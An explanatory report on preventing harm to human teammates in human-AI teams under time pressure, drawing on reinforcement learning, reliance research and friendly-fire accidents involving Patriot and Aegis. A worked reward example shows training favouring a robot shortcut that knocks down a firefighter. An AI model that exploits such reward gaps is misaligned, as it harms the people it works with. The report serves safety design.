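# Avoiding Harm to Human Teammates in Mixed Human-AI Teams under Time Pressure

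## What counts as harm to a human teammate, and what time pressure changes

In mixed human-AI teams, people and AI systems work together toward the same goal. Researchers have studied these teams in hospitals, workplaces, aircraft and video games. The AI system may only offer advice, or it may steer a machine or aim a weapon close to the people it works with. It can injure, hinder or mislead its human teammates, and time pressure tends to make these harms harder to prevent. Preventing them draws on military safety, robotics, psychology and machine learning.

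A robot can harm a human teammate directly, by obstructing her, or when she relies on it wrongly. Suppose a firefighter and a forty-kilogram search robot that picks its own route are checking rooms along a smoke-filled hotel corridor. If the robot turns sharply toward a doorway and rolls over her foot, that is direct harm. If it stops across the corridor to scan a room while she is trying to get out, that is obstruction, and the twenty seconds of air she loses leave her weaker for whatever comes next. If it marks a room on her display as safe to enter, and she walks in without testing the floor, which has burned through, she comes to harm by relying on it wrongly.

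Bumpers and a speed limit would have prevented the crushed foot but not the fall through the floor, and a slower robot might well block the corridor for longer. Relying on the robot too little can also cause harm. If it had correctly reported a missing floor and the firefighter had ignored the warning after a morning of false alarms, she would still have fallen. These routes to harm also affect one another. Someone who has seen the robot stop for her a dozen times will step in front of it more readily, so misplaced reliance can lead to a crushed foot.

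Obstruction is the easiest of these to overlook, because it causes no physical injury and can affect the humans as a group. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), which covers training machine teammates for larger teams, warns that a poorly aligned AI teammate could disrupt coordination among the humans. For example, two firefighters who normally keep a hand on each other's shoulder cannot do so if a robot is between them.

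### The basic terms

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out its own actions, in software or through a machine. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word similarly, for systems that perceive, reason and act within their environment. A human teammate is a person who shares the agent's goal and whom its actions can affect while they work together, even at a distance. For example, a mistake in a robot's map can affect a firefighter who is following the map two floors below the robot. A mixed team has at least one person and at least one agent.

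Researchers use the word "team" loosely. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted the experiments in 53 papers and found five distinct kinds of team. In one paper, a person and an AI system check faces at the entrance to a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI system take reconnaissance photographs from the air. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer freely from one kind of team to another. This matters for safety because a result about advice on a screen may apply poorly to a machine in a corridor.

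Friendly fire is an attack by one's own side that hits, or nearly hits, one's own people. Soldiers call it fratricide when it kills, and some military manuals also use that word for woundings. The search robot is unarmed, but automated weapons have killed friendly troops in war. Deconfliction means arranging actions in space and time so that members of the same side do not endanger one another. In aviation, according to the online encyclopedia Citizendium, this involves planning enough separation between aircraft, monitoring for collisions and having standard evasive procedures ready. In the corridor, it could be as simple as a rule that the robot keeps to the left wall.

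*JSP 375 Chapter 16*, part of the British defence safety manual, defines an accident as an event that results in injury, ill health or death. A near miss is an event that could have caused any of these, or damaged property, but did no harm. If the robot's track passes two centimetres from the firefighter's boot, that is a near miss, and a safety officer can learn from it without anyone having been hurt.

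Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is the attitude of expecting an agent to help with one's goals in an uncertain situation that leaves one vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the map or letting the robot go ahead. Operators may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but not rely on it because they have no time to switch it on. Lee and See call inappropriate reliance misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped.

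In the same scheme, overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and calibration is how closely trust matches what it can do. Well-calibrated trust can therefore be high or low. If the robot's "safe" mark is reliable in dry rooms but unreliable in steamy ones, a well-calibrated firefighter follows it in dry rooms and tests the floor in steamy ones.

### How an agent learns to act

Many agents in this field learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action. Its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward along with its next observation. Over a very large number of steps, usually in simulation, a training program adjusts the agent to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The program is designed to increase the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is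 the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Anything designers leave out of the reward has no direct influence on training. Say they give the search robot 10 points for each person it finds and deduct 1 point for each second it takes. A shortcut past the firefighter saves 8 seconds but knocks her down one time in ten. With no penalty for knocking her down, the shortcut gains the robot 8 points, so training will favour it. A 50-point penalty subtracts only 5 points on average, so training still favours the shortcut. Training favours waiting for her only if the penalty is more than 80 points.

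Training produces a policy, which is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network. If a robot avoids running over a firefighter, it does so because collisions reduced its reward in similar training situations. Nobody can inspect the network and find a line that forbids such collisions. In a situation unlike any from training, the policy still produces an action, which may be terrible.

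Self-play means training an agent with copies of itself as partners or opponents, so no person has to sit through millions of practice rounds. Its weakness in teamwork is that a copy shares the agent's habits. Two copies of the search robot may learn to pass each other at full speed without colliding by always keeping to the left, but a firefighter who steps to the other side will walk into the robot. Research on ad hoc teamwork studies how to get an agent to work well with partners it has not trained with.

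### Time available against time required

Time pressure means having less time to decide than a careful decision needs. A deadline alone does not create it, since someone with an hour to do a ten-minute job will not feel rushed. In *Combining Time and Intensity Effects in Assessing Operator Information-Processing Load*, Hendy, Liao and Milgram (1997) built a model in which the ratio of time required to time available determines both how loaded operators feel and how well they perform, and tested it on data from simulated air traffic control.

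There are other ways to combine time needed and time available. If the firefighter needs 12 seconds to test a floor properly and has 8, she is 4 seconds short and the ratio is 1.5. If she needs 120 seconds to search a whole suite and has 116, she is also 4 seconds short, but the ratio is only 1.03, and few people would call the two jobs equally rushed. *Time-pressure perception and decision making* (Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello, 2015) compared a ratio model, a difference model and a relative difference model, which scales the shortfall to the times involved. The relative difference model fitted best. The human participants rated how pressed they would feel by tasks they only read about.

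A designer can relieve the time pressure in two ways. Sending the robot in earlier gives the firefighter more time, and a display that shows when the robot last scanned a floor reduces the time she needs.

Checking a teammate's work takes effort and time, as *Measurement of Trust in Automation* notes, and people weigh that against the benefit of checking. When seconds are scarce, the time is harder to spare, and people check less. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 people compare pairs of faces with help from an automated aid that was right 92.3 percent of the time. The aid improved their accuracy most when they were most hurried, and it lowered their accuracy whenever it was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, the average weight that 28 participants gave to AI advice rose modestly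 under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54. Both experiments measured people's judgements, and neither put anyone in danger.

Other results point the opposite way. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on decision support for medical emergencies, draws on earlier work in which people with more time were more willing to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation. Perhaps hurried people stick to whichever answer came first, whether it was the machine's or their own. That explanation is incomplete, because participants in the face-matching experiment gave their own answer before they saw the aid's. But the time limit in that experiment restricted how long they could look at the faces, and someone who has barely seen the evidence has little basis for rejecting a machine's confident answer. The firefighter in the smoke is probably closer to that case.

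Time pressure also favours habit, because a habitual response is ready sooner than one worked out from a goal. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained people for six days to press particular buttons in response to pictures, then changed some of the pairings. With less than half a second to prepare, participants were right on about 64 percent of the changed pairings and 89 percent of the unchanged ones, and the gap shrank when they had longer. When the task was to withhold the old response, extra time did not improve performance as clearly. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) found that 60 people could partly suppress a habit that conflicted with their goal, even with 600 milliseconds to respond. Both studies used key presses, and we can only guess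 how far the results apply to someone who has left buildings by the same drill for ten years and now has a robot in the way.

**What hurry does to the agent.** Less time means fewer observations. If a single heat image taken through smoke mistakes a crouching firefighter for debris one time in five, and the errors in successive images are independent, then a majority vote over five images brings the error down to about 6 percent. An agent that must act on the first image is stuck with 20. (Independence is a generous assumption. Smoke that spoils one image will often spoil the next.)

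The surroundings also keep changing while the agent computes. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) splits an agent's delay into the time it takes to observe, compute an action and apply it. If these take the search robot 0.1, 0.25 and 0.15 seconds, a firefighter moving at 1.2 metres per second covers 60 centimetres in that half second, and the robot steers around the place where she used to be. A larger network can make this worse, because in the layered networks that *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines, each layer's running time makes the observation older by the time the agent acts on it.

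In standard reinforcement learning, the simulated environment waits for the agent's decision, so deciding slowly has no consequences. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) removed the wait. Its agent has a fast reflex policy that supplies an action at every moment while a slower search looks for a better one, and a small additional network chooses how long to search. Across five games, including real-time versions of Pac-Man and Tetris, this did better than any fixed amount of planning. The experiments involved no people and measured performance in the game, but it seems true more generally that the right amount of thinking depends on the situation, and that an agent that always deliberates will sometimes act too late.

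In a mixed team, both effects happen at the same time, so the firefighter stops checking the robot's marks just when the robot is making them from fewer images.

### Why a good team score can hide harm

Developers commonly judge a team by its score, a single number for how well the team did its task. In an invented example, a fire service runs 100 drills with each of two agents, awards 10 points per person found, and subtracts 1 point per minute.

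| Agent | People found | Minutes used | Team score | Partners injured | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 180 | 600 | 1,200 | 1 | 6 |
| Robot B | 170 | 500 | 1,200 | 9 | 31 |

Robot B does not slow down near its partner, which saves 100 minutes. It also injures eight more firefighters, who then stop searching, and the team finds ten fewer people. The injuries lower the score because fewer people are found, but the time saved exactly offsets that loss. With a penalty of 20 points per injury, Robot B would score 1,020 and the other robot 1,180. An even faster Robot B could still make up the difference, which is a reason to report injuries and near misses separately, whatever the score includes.

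Experiments support the general point that scores leave things out. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) had people play the cooperative card game Hanabi with various agents. Several measures of an agent's behaviour were at least as good as the final score at predicting which teammates people preferred. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) tested agents with a program standing in for the human. In tasks that a player could finish without cooperating, the agent that earned the highest reward showed the least constructive cooperation. Reward was a much better guide to cooperation in tasks that required it. Neither paper counted injuries, so for now the claim that scores hide injuries rests on arithmetic like that in the table.

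Preventing harm starts with studying past accidents. The next steps are telling teammates from threats, keeping the agent and person apart, and training the agent, including for partners it has never worked with. The agent is then tested with simulated teammates before real ones. The last step is helping people rely on the agent when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

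## Learning from friendly-fire accidents with automated weapons

Some of the best-documented cases of automated machines harming, and sometimes killing, people on their own side come from air defence, where boards of inquiry reconstruct accidents almost minute by minute. Engineers wrote the rules for Patriot and Aegis, the two weapon systems at the centre of these cases. Neither system learned its behaviour by trial and error, so the accidents are poor evidence about how a trained policy would behave, though they are good evidence about how people work with fast automation.

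One way to study an accident is to work backwards from the harm and ask, at each step, who could have stopped it, what they knew and how long they had. It is important to consider only what they knew at the time, because anyone who knows the aircraft was friendly will easily find signs that the crew "should" have noticed, an error called hindsight bias.

### The Tornado, March 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against missiles and aircraft. Its computer classifies whatever its radar detects. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

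On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment automatically sent the aircraft an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query and got no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator.

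The Patriot crew's last chance to avoid shooting down the Tornado was to wait. The British board of inquiry thought that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice with false alarms.

Better information could also have saved the aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wide view of the airspace. The missing equipment may also explain why the battery lacked the codes for one of the two IFF modes in use. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure of a kind that the cockpit might not display. The airmen could not follow the procedure for flying home without IFF because they did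 not know that theirs had failed.

There were also chances to prevent the accident before take-off. The planners who wrote the return procedures could have routed aircraft away from the Patriot batteries. Engineers had programmed the computer to recognise anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and those broad criteria fitted a Tornado coming in to land. The board thought criteria based on Iraq's known weapons would have been much tighter.

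Safeguards are more likely to fail together when their failures share a cause, so an accident that gets past several of them may be less of a coincidence than it looks. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently, all three fail together once in a thousand times. If two of them always fail together because they depend on the same equipment, all three fail once in a hundred times. In the Tornado case, the missing communications equipment was probably a shared cause of this kind.

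The computer classified the jet, and people decided to fire. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. Replacing that crew with another trained the same way would have changed little.

### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. The engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that batteries therefore stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

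On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to a command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later another battery reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target, and each report made everyone more confident in the others.

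The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

According to Central Command, the command centre ordered the launch, but according to Hawley, nobody decided to fire. Hawley's account is more detailed, and he later discussed the findings with the officer who led the Army's inquiry, but the public record does not show which account is correct.

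Hawley also writes that there was no missile. Radar interference had produced a false track, and the interceptor found nothing there and homed in on the F/A-18 instead. *Machine Failing*, an article on how software contributes to military accidents, attributes such "ghost tracks" to Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft. If that is what happened, the two batteries' reports were not independent, and their agreement should have counted for much less than it did.

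The standby rule was reasonable but badly flawed, because the step that ended the second look also launched the weapon. A separate firing command would have removed the flaw, and a clear reminder on the director's display that the batteries were in automatic mode might have done so too. An Army board thought the director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. Central Command eventually decided against any discipline.

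The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The rule prevented further shootdowns, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, and it was lucky that no more missiles came.

### Is the 18 percent figure right?

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives Patriot's fratricide rate in the war as 18 percent of engagements. US units had 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18.2 percent) against friendly aircraft. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* gives the same counts.

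*Machine Failing* puts the figure at 25 percent, or three incidents in 12 engagements. In the extra incident, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot then destroyed the battery with a missile. That was friendly fire, but the Patriot did not shoot, so 18 percent is the better estimate of how often Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft. That estimate rests on very few events. With one fewer shootdown it would have been 10 percent, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent.

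The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted some 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the campaign. Patriot shot down about one in 20,000 of them, so the 18 percent figure is also not the share of friendly aircraft it saw and misjudged. Suppose a system detects every real missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights and nine missiles, it would raise nine true alarms and about four false ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would be false, even though it judged about 99.99 percent of the friendly flights correctly.

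### What the investigators concluded about automation and training

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but found three shortfalls behind the friendly fire. First, the encrypted mode of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly. It had already done so in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, the air-defence systems did not share a common picture of the sky. Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board called for safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control.

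According to Hawley, engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a Cold War system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, busier airspace, where tracks are easier to confuse, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to trust the automatic mode and cut crews' training and experience. Operational tests had already revealed classification errors, but Hawley found that neither the software upgrades nor the training dealt with them properly. Crews practised what an official inquiry called "rote drills".

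Hawley thinks more operator control is only a partial answer because people are bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. The general who asked for his help described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if the rules require human control. He wants crews to study difficult cases to learn when to trust the system, and developers to test designs with users early enough to change them. He would keep the automatic mode because a large missile attack could overwhelm human operators.

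*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the Army and its contractors developed the software. It argues that more experienced crews probably wouldn't have made much difference, given how little time and information they had. That seems too strong for the Tornado case, since the British board thought a short delay would probably have been enough, and a crew used to false alarms might have waited. But waiting might have killed the crew if they had faced a real anti-radiation missile, so better information would have helped more than patience. The argument is more convincing for the F/A-18, because the false track and the confusing launch procedure were both built into the system.

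The Army now teaches crews how to question the Patriot system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea against Houthi forces from Yemen. The group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Then, within about a minute, the cruiser fired missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier, having identified them as enemy cruise missiles. The two airmen in the leading jet ejected just before impact and survived. The missile fired at the second jet passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

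The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The last safeguard was a cease-fire order. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the officer supervising the battle gave no order to stop for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. A prompt order might have come too late for the second jet, but it would have protected anyone behind it. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

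The cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing on and off for weeks before the shootdown, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know it was not working. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly, including for about three hours that evening. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was also having problems. Sailors on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the approaching jets were labeled "unknown".

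People who think their IFF works will treat an aircraft's silence as evidence that it is hostile, but they would give that silence almost no weight if they knew the IFF was broken. A plain warning that the IFF had stopped updating could therefore have changed the decision, without requiring any AI.

Commanders could have kept the ships together in the preceding weeks. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and it took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The group had also done little joint training. One official told investigators that a longer exercise would have given the group a chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

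U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing factors: too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", which roughly means crew members speaking up when a colleague is about to make a mistake. The investigators held the cruiser's captain responsible because they judged the decision to shoot wrong given all the information available. They added that action at several levels could have prevented it. The IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and TWZ reports that the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that links such ships' sensors and weapons.

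Automation mattered in this case mainly because of the information it failed to provide. The captain decided to fire based on a picture of the situation that faulty machines and a poorly coordinated group had put together.

### The losses of 2026

Much less is known about the three US F-15s that went down over Kuwait in the early weeks of the war with Iran. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, attributes all three losses to friendly fire but does not describe how it happened, so they cannot be used as evidence for or against automation.

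On 4 December 2026 the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and survived. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command attributed the incident to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after several Iranian drone and missile threats. This was the military's first public explanation (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Officials have not said whether an automated system contributed to the error, and the full investigation is continuing.

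### Patriot and Aegis: similar machines, different habits

Aegis and Patriot can both identify a track and fire at it without human input, and both let a person halt the engagement. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the Army and the Navy chose to use them. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy has several qualified sailors help identify a contact, even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned these sailors that the IFF might be malfunctioning.

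The Navy's approach has failed too. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Kahn and colleagues think the crew misread the system under extreme stress. *Machine Failing* suggests instead that Aegis may have reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy plane landing elsewhere. Sailors who asked about the old number would then have received the wrong aircraft's altitude. That would make the accident partly a design failure.

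The comparison shows that an organisation can choose how much to leave to a machine, but it cannot show which choice is safer, because there have been few accidents and the jobs differ. A ballistic missile, for example, leaves less time for discussion than most aircraft do. The Gettysburg shootdown, a month after Kahn and colleagues published, is another reason not to treat the Navy's practice as the solution.

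The two approaches also become similar when time runs out. Under the 1991 Navy manual, sailors who were short of time and could not get a correct IFF reply were to assume the contact was an enemy. Patriot's software likewise treated a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft was hostile. Either approach could endanger a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

### Does close combat need human judgment?

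In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) argues against letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little ambiguity. On a wartime street, however, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to work out which. Ramos believes that AI compares patterns but cannot judge, and that more data or computing power will not change this.

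Ramos bases the argument on a personal mistake. In Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, Ramos's Ranger platoon had radio intercepts suggesting the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to shoot, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

Experienced soldiers with good support made this error, so it hardly shows that human judgment prevents friendly fire. It also doesn't show that a machine would have done better, since software given the same intercepts and sightings might well have reached the same conclusion.

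Ramos thinks AI could have helped by combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but also writes that every input supported the same conclusion. A useful warning would therefore have needed information that had not reached Ramos, perhaps the positions of the other platoons. Software could plausibly supply that without any authority to fire. On the Gettysburg, contradictory information was already available, and the difficulty was getting the right person to notice it in time.

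Ramos's division of labour, in which the machine informs and the human decides, can break down under time pressure. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado formally had this arrangement, but with a minute to decide and training to trust the system, they mostly confirmed the computer's identification. Both the Patriot and the Gettysburg accidents happened in the sky, which Ramos considers the easier setting. If automated identification fails there, the case for caution on the ground is stronger, but that case rests on today's error rates and does not establish that machines can never judge. The accidents support keeping a person in the decision where there is time to think, and using software to look for reasons not to fire.

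### From failures to prevention

The table matches the main failures in the Patriot and Gettysburg cases with the later steps that address them. Some matches are analogies because these weapons were not learning agents.

| Failure | Where it appeared | Step that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| IFF stopped working and its users did not know | Tornado, Gettysburg | Telling teammates from threats |
| Agreement between sources that may have shared an error | F/A-18 | Telling teammates from threats |
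| Flight routes or plans not coordinated with the people controlling the weapons | Tornado, Gettysburg | Keeping the agent and the person safely apart |
| Ending a safety pause also fired the weapon | F/A-18 | Keeping the agent and the person safely apart |
| Training favoured firing early over avoiding false alarms | Tornado | Training the agent not to hurt or obstruct its partners |
| Units had little practice working together | Gettysburg | Preparing the agent for people it has never worked with |
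| Tests revealed errors that nobody properly fixed | Both Patriot cases | Testing with scripted and simulated teammates |
| Crews practised routines more than confusing situations | Both Patriot cases | Testing with real people under time pressure |
| Crews trusted equipment more than it deserved | All three | Helping people rely on the agent when it is right and not when it is wrong |

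## Telling teammates from threats

The Tornado's failure to answer an identification query was taken as a sign that it was hostile, although the two airmen on board were friendly. A machine that works near both teammates and enemies needs a better way to tell them apart, and so do the people who work with it.

An identification aid is a device that shows whether a detected person or vehicle is a known friend. Some aids send a query and wait for a coded reply. Others check the reported positions of friendly forces. Cameras and recognition software can add evidence from appearance. Work on these aids became more urgent after the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire caused 24 percent of American combat deaths, according to *Who Goes There*, a 1993 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

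### Asking for a coded reply

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a radar operator or gunner sends a coded signal towards an unidentified aircraft or vehicle. If the aircraft or vehicle has a working transponder (a radio that replies automatically) with the right codes, the transponder sends a coded reply, and the operator or gunner sees or hears "friend".

IFF has been harder to build for ground forces because of its cost, size and weight, and because cluttered surroundings interfere with the signals. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, describe a US system that worked between combat vehicles 150 to 5,500 metres apart. It sent a query automatically when a gunner measured the range to a target, and the whole exchange took less than a second. A planned version for foot soldiers had a laser on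 the rifle to send the query and a radio on the helmet to reply.

An enemy who could imitate the reply would be safe from attack, so armies encrypt the signals and change the codes often. But a friend with outdated codes then looks the same as a stranger. Terrain, dust or damp can also block the signal. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, cites an estimate that the soldiers' hardware was nearly 99 percent reliable, but expected it to be much less reliable in combat, where batteries run down, antennas break and some allies have no transponder.

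A correct reply is strong evidence of a friend. If no reply comes, the party's identity is still unknown, since it could be an enemy, a civilian or a teammate with a flat battery.

### How likely is a silent aircraft to be friendly?

Suppose 100 aircraft approach a ship, 90 of them friendly and 10 enemy. Friends reply 95 percent of the time and enemies never do. On average, 4.5 friends and all 10 enemies stay silent, so a silent aircraft is friendly with probability 4.5/14.5, or 31 percent. The chance that it is an enemy is therefore 69 percent, not the 95 percent that someone might wrongly infer from how often friends reply.

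| Share of friends that reply | Silent friends | Silent enemies | Chance that a silent aircraft is friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 60% | 36 | 10 | 78% |
| 0% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

In the last row the IFF is completely broken, so the chance is just the share of friends in the sky.

If p is the share of aircraft that are friendly and r is the probability that a friend replies, a silent aircraft is friendly with probability p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]. So p matters as much as the quality of the equipment. The 2003 Iraq campaign had about 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile, so a 95 percent reply rate would leave 200 silent friends for each missile, and even a 99.9 percent rate would leave four. Silence alone would have been a very poor reason to fire, though crews have other evidence to go on because missiles and aircraft usually fly differently.

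Querying an aircraft again helps only if the failure is temporary. If each query fails 5 percent of the time for a temporary reason, such as a wing blocking the antenna, a second query reduces the 4.5 silent friends to about 0.2, and an aircraft that stays silent twice has only a 2 percent chance of being friendly. If the 5 percent are aircraft with dead transponders, they will never reply, and the chance that a silent aircraft is friendly remains 31 percent.

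### Tracking where friends are

The other main method is to track one's own people. Each vehicle or soldier carries a satellite-navigation receiver and sends its position over a network, which combines the reports into a shared map. Armed forces call this blue-force tracking, after the colour that marks friends on the map. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* reported that much better tracking was a prime objective of the US services after the 2003 war.

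A map can show a friend behind a wall, where no laser would reach, before anyone takes aim. An agent can also use it to plan a route. But the map leaves out anyone who has no tracker or has lost their network connection, so an empty spot also means "unknown."

The positions also go out of date. Bryant and Smith wrote that a lag of several minutes was typical of such systems, while some military exercises aimed for ten seconds. In ten seconds, a soldier walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 metres and a truck at 50 kilometres per hour moves about 140 metres. With a three-minute lag, the truck could be 2.5 kilometres from its symbol. A gunner might then see a vehicle where the map shows no friendly unit, which looks like evidence of an enemy.

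### What a camera can and cannot settle

Recognition software learns categories from labelled images and scores each new image for every category. It can often tell a person from a vehicle, or one type of vehicle from another, and it may recognise a uniform, but this does not establish which side someone is on. Bryant and Smith note that friendly, neutral and enemy forces increasingly use similar or even identical equipment. Small drones are an especially hard case because a commercial quadcopter looks the same whoever launched it. A sharper image would not help much without a reply, a reported position or a known flight plan.

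Software with only two categories, "friend" and "enemy", gives a civilian in an unfamiliar coat one label or the other, sometimes with high confidence, because its scores usually add up to 100 percent. The designer has to add a rule that lets it decline to answer.

Overall accuracy can also hide mistakes about friends. Suppose 90 of 100 test images show enemies and 10 show friends. Software that labels 95 of the images correctly could still mislabel five of the 10 friends.

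An image is more useful in combination with other evidence. Take the 14.5 silent aircraft again, and suppose the software labels 80 percent of friendly aircraft and 80 percent of enemy aircraft correctly. It will call 0.9 of the silent friends and eight of the enemies hostile. So when both the silence and the image point to an enemy, the aircraft is still friendly about 10 percent of the time. If the IFF reply rate falls to 60 percent, that figure rises to 47 percent. (This assumes that the two kinds of error are unrelated.)

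People also have to judge by appearance, and they seem to adapt when appearances are less reliable. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Bryant and Smith (2009) varied whether friends and enemies in a simulated shooting task looked and behaved as expected. Participants did not shoot significantly more friends when the cues were uncertain. When it was the friends who sometimes looked wrong, participants became markedly more reluctant to shoot, and uncertain cues affected how many enemies they hit.

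Wilchek and colleagues (2026) argue in a workshop paper that trustworthy recognition software reports its reliability, its uncertainty and the source of its information to users, instead of just a confidence score. Their system updates its estimate of how far to trust an AI source as people give feedback. It uses a Dirichlet–categorical model, which in essence counts outcomes. If the count starts with one imagined success and one imagined failure, a camera that has been right 8 times out of 10 gets an estimated reliability of 75 percent, and one that has been right 80 times out of 100 gets 79 percent. Users should know that the first estimate is about three times as uncertain, even though the two are close.

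Buyers of 2026 recognition software, whether it identifies soldiers, trucks or drones, need to know how often it mistakes a friend for an enemy, measured with the uniforms, vehicles and weather it will encounter. Good presentation does not establish this rate. The experiments with people do not establish it either, because the researchers simulated the aids and chose their error rates.

### Do the aids protect friends?

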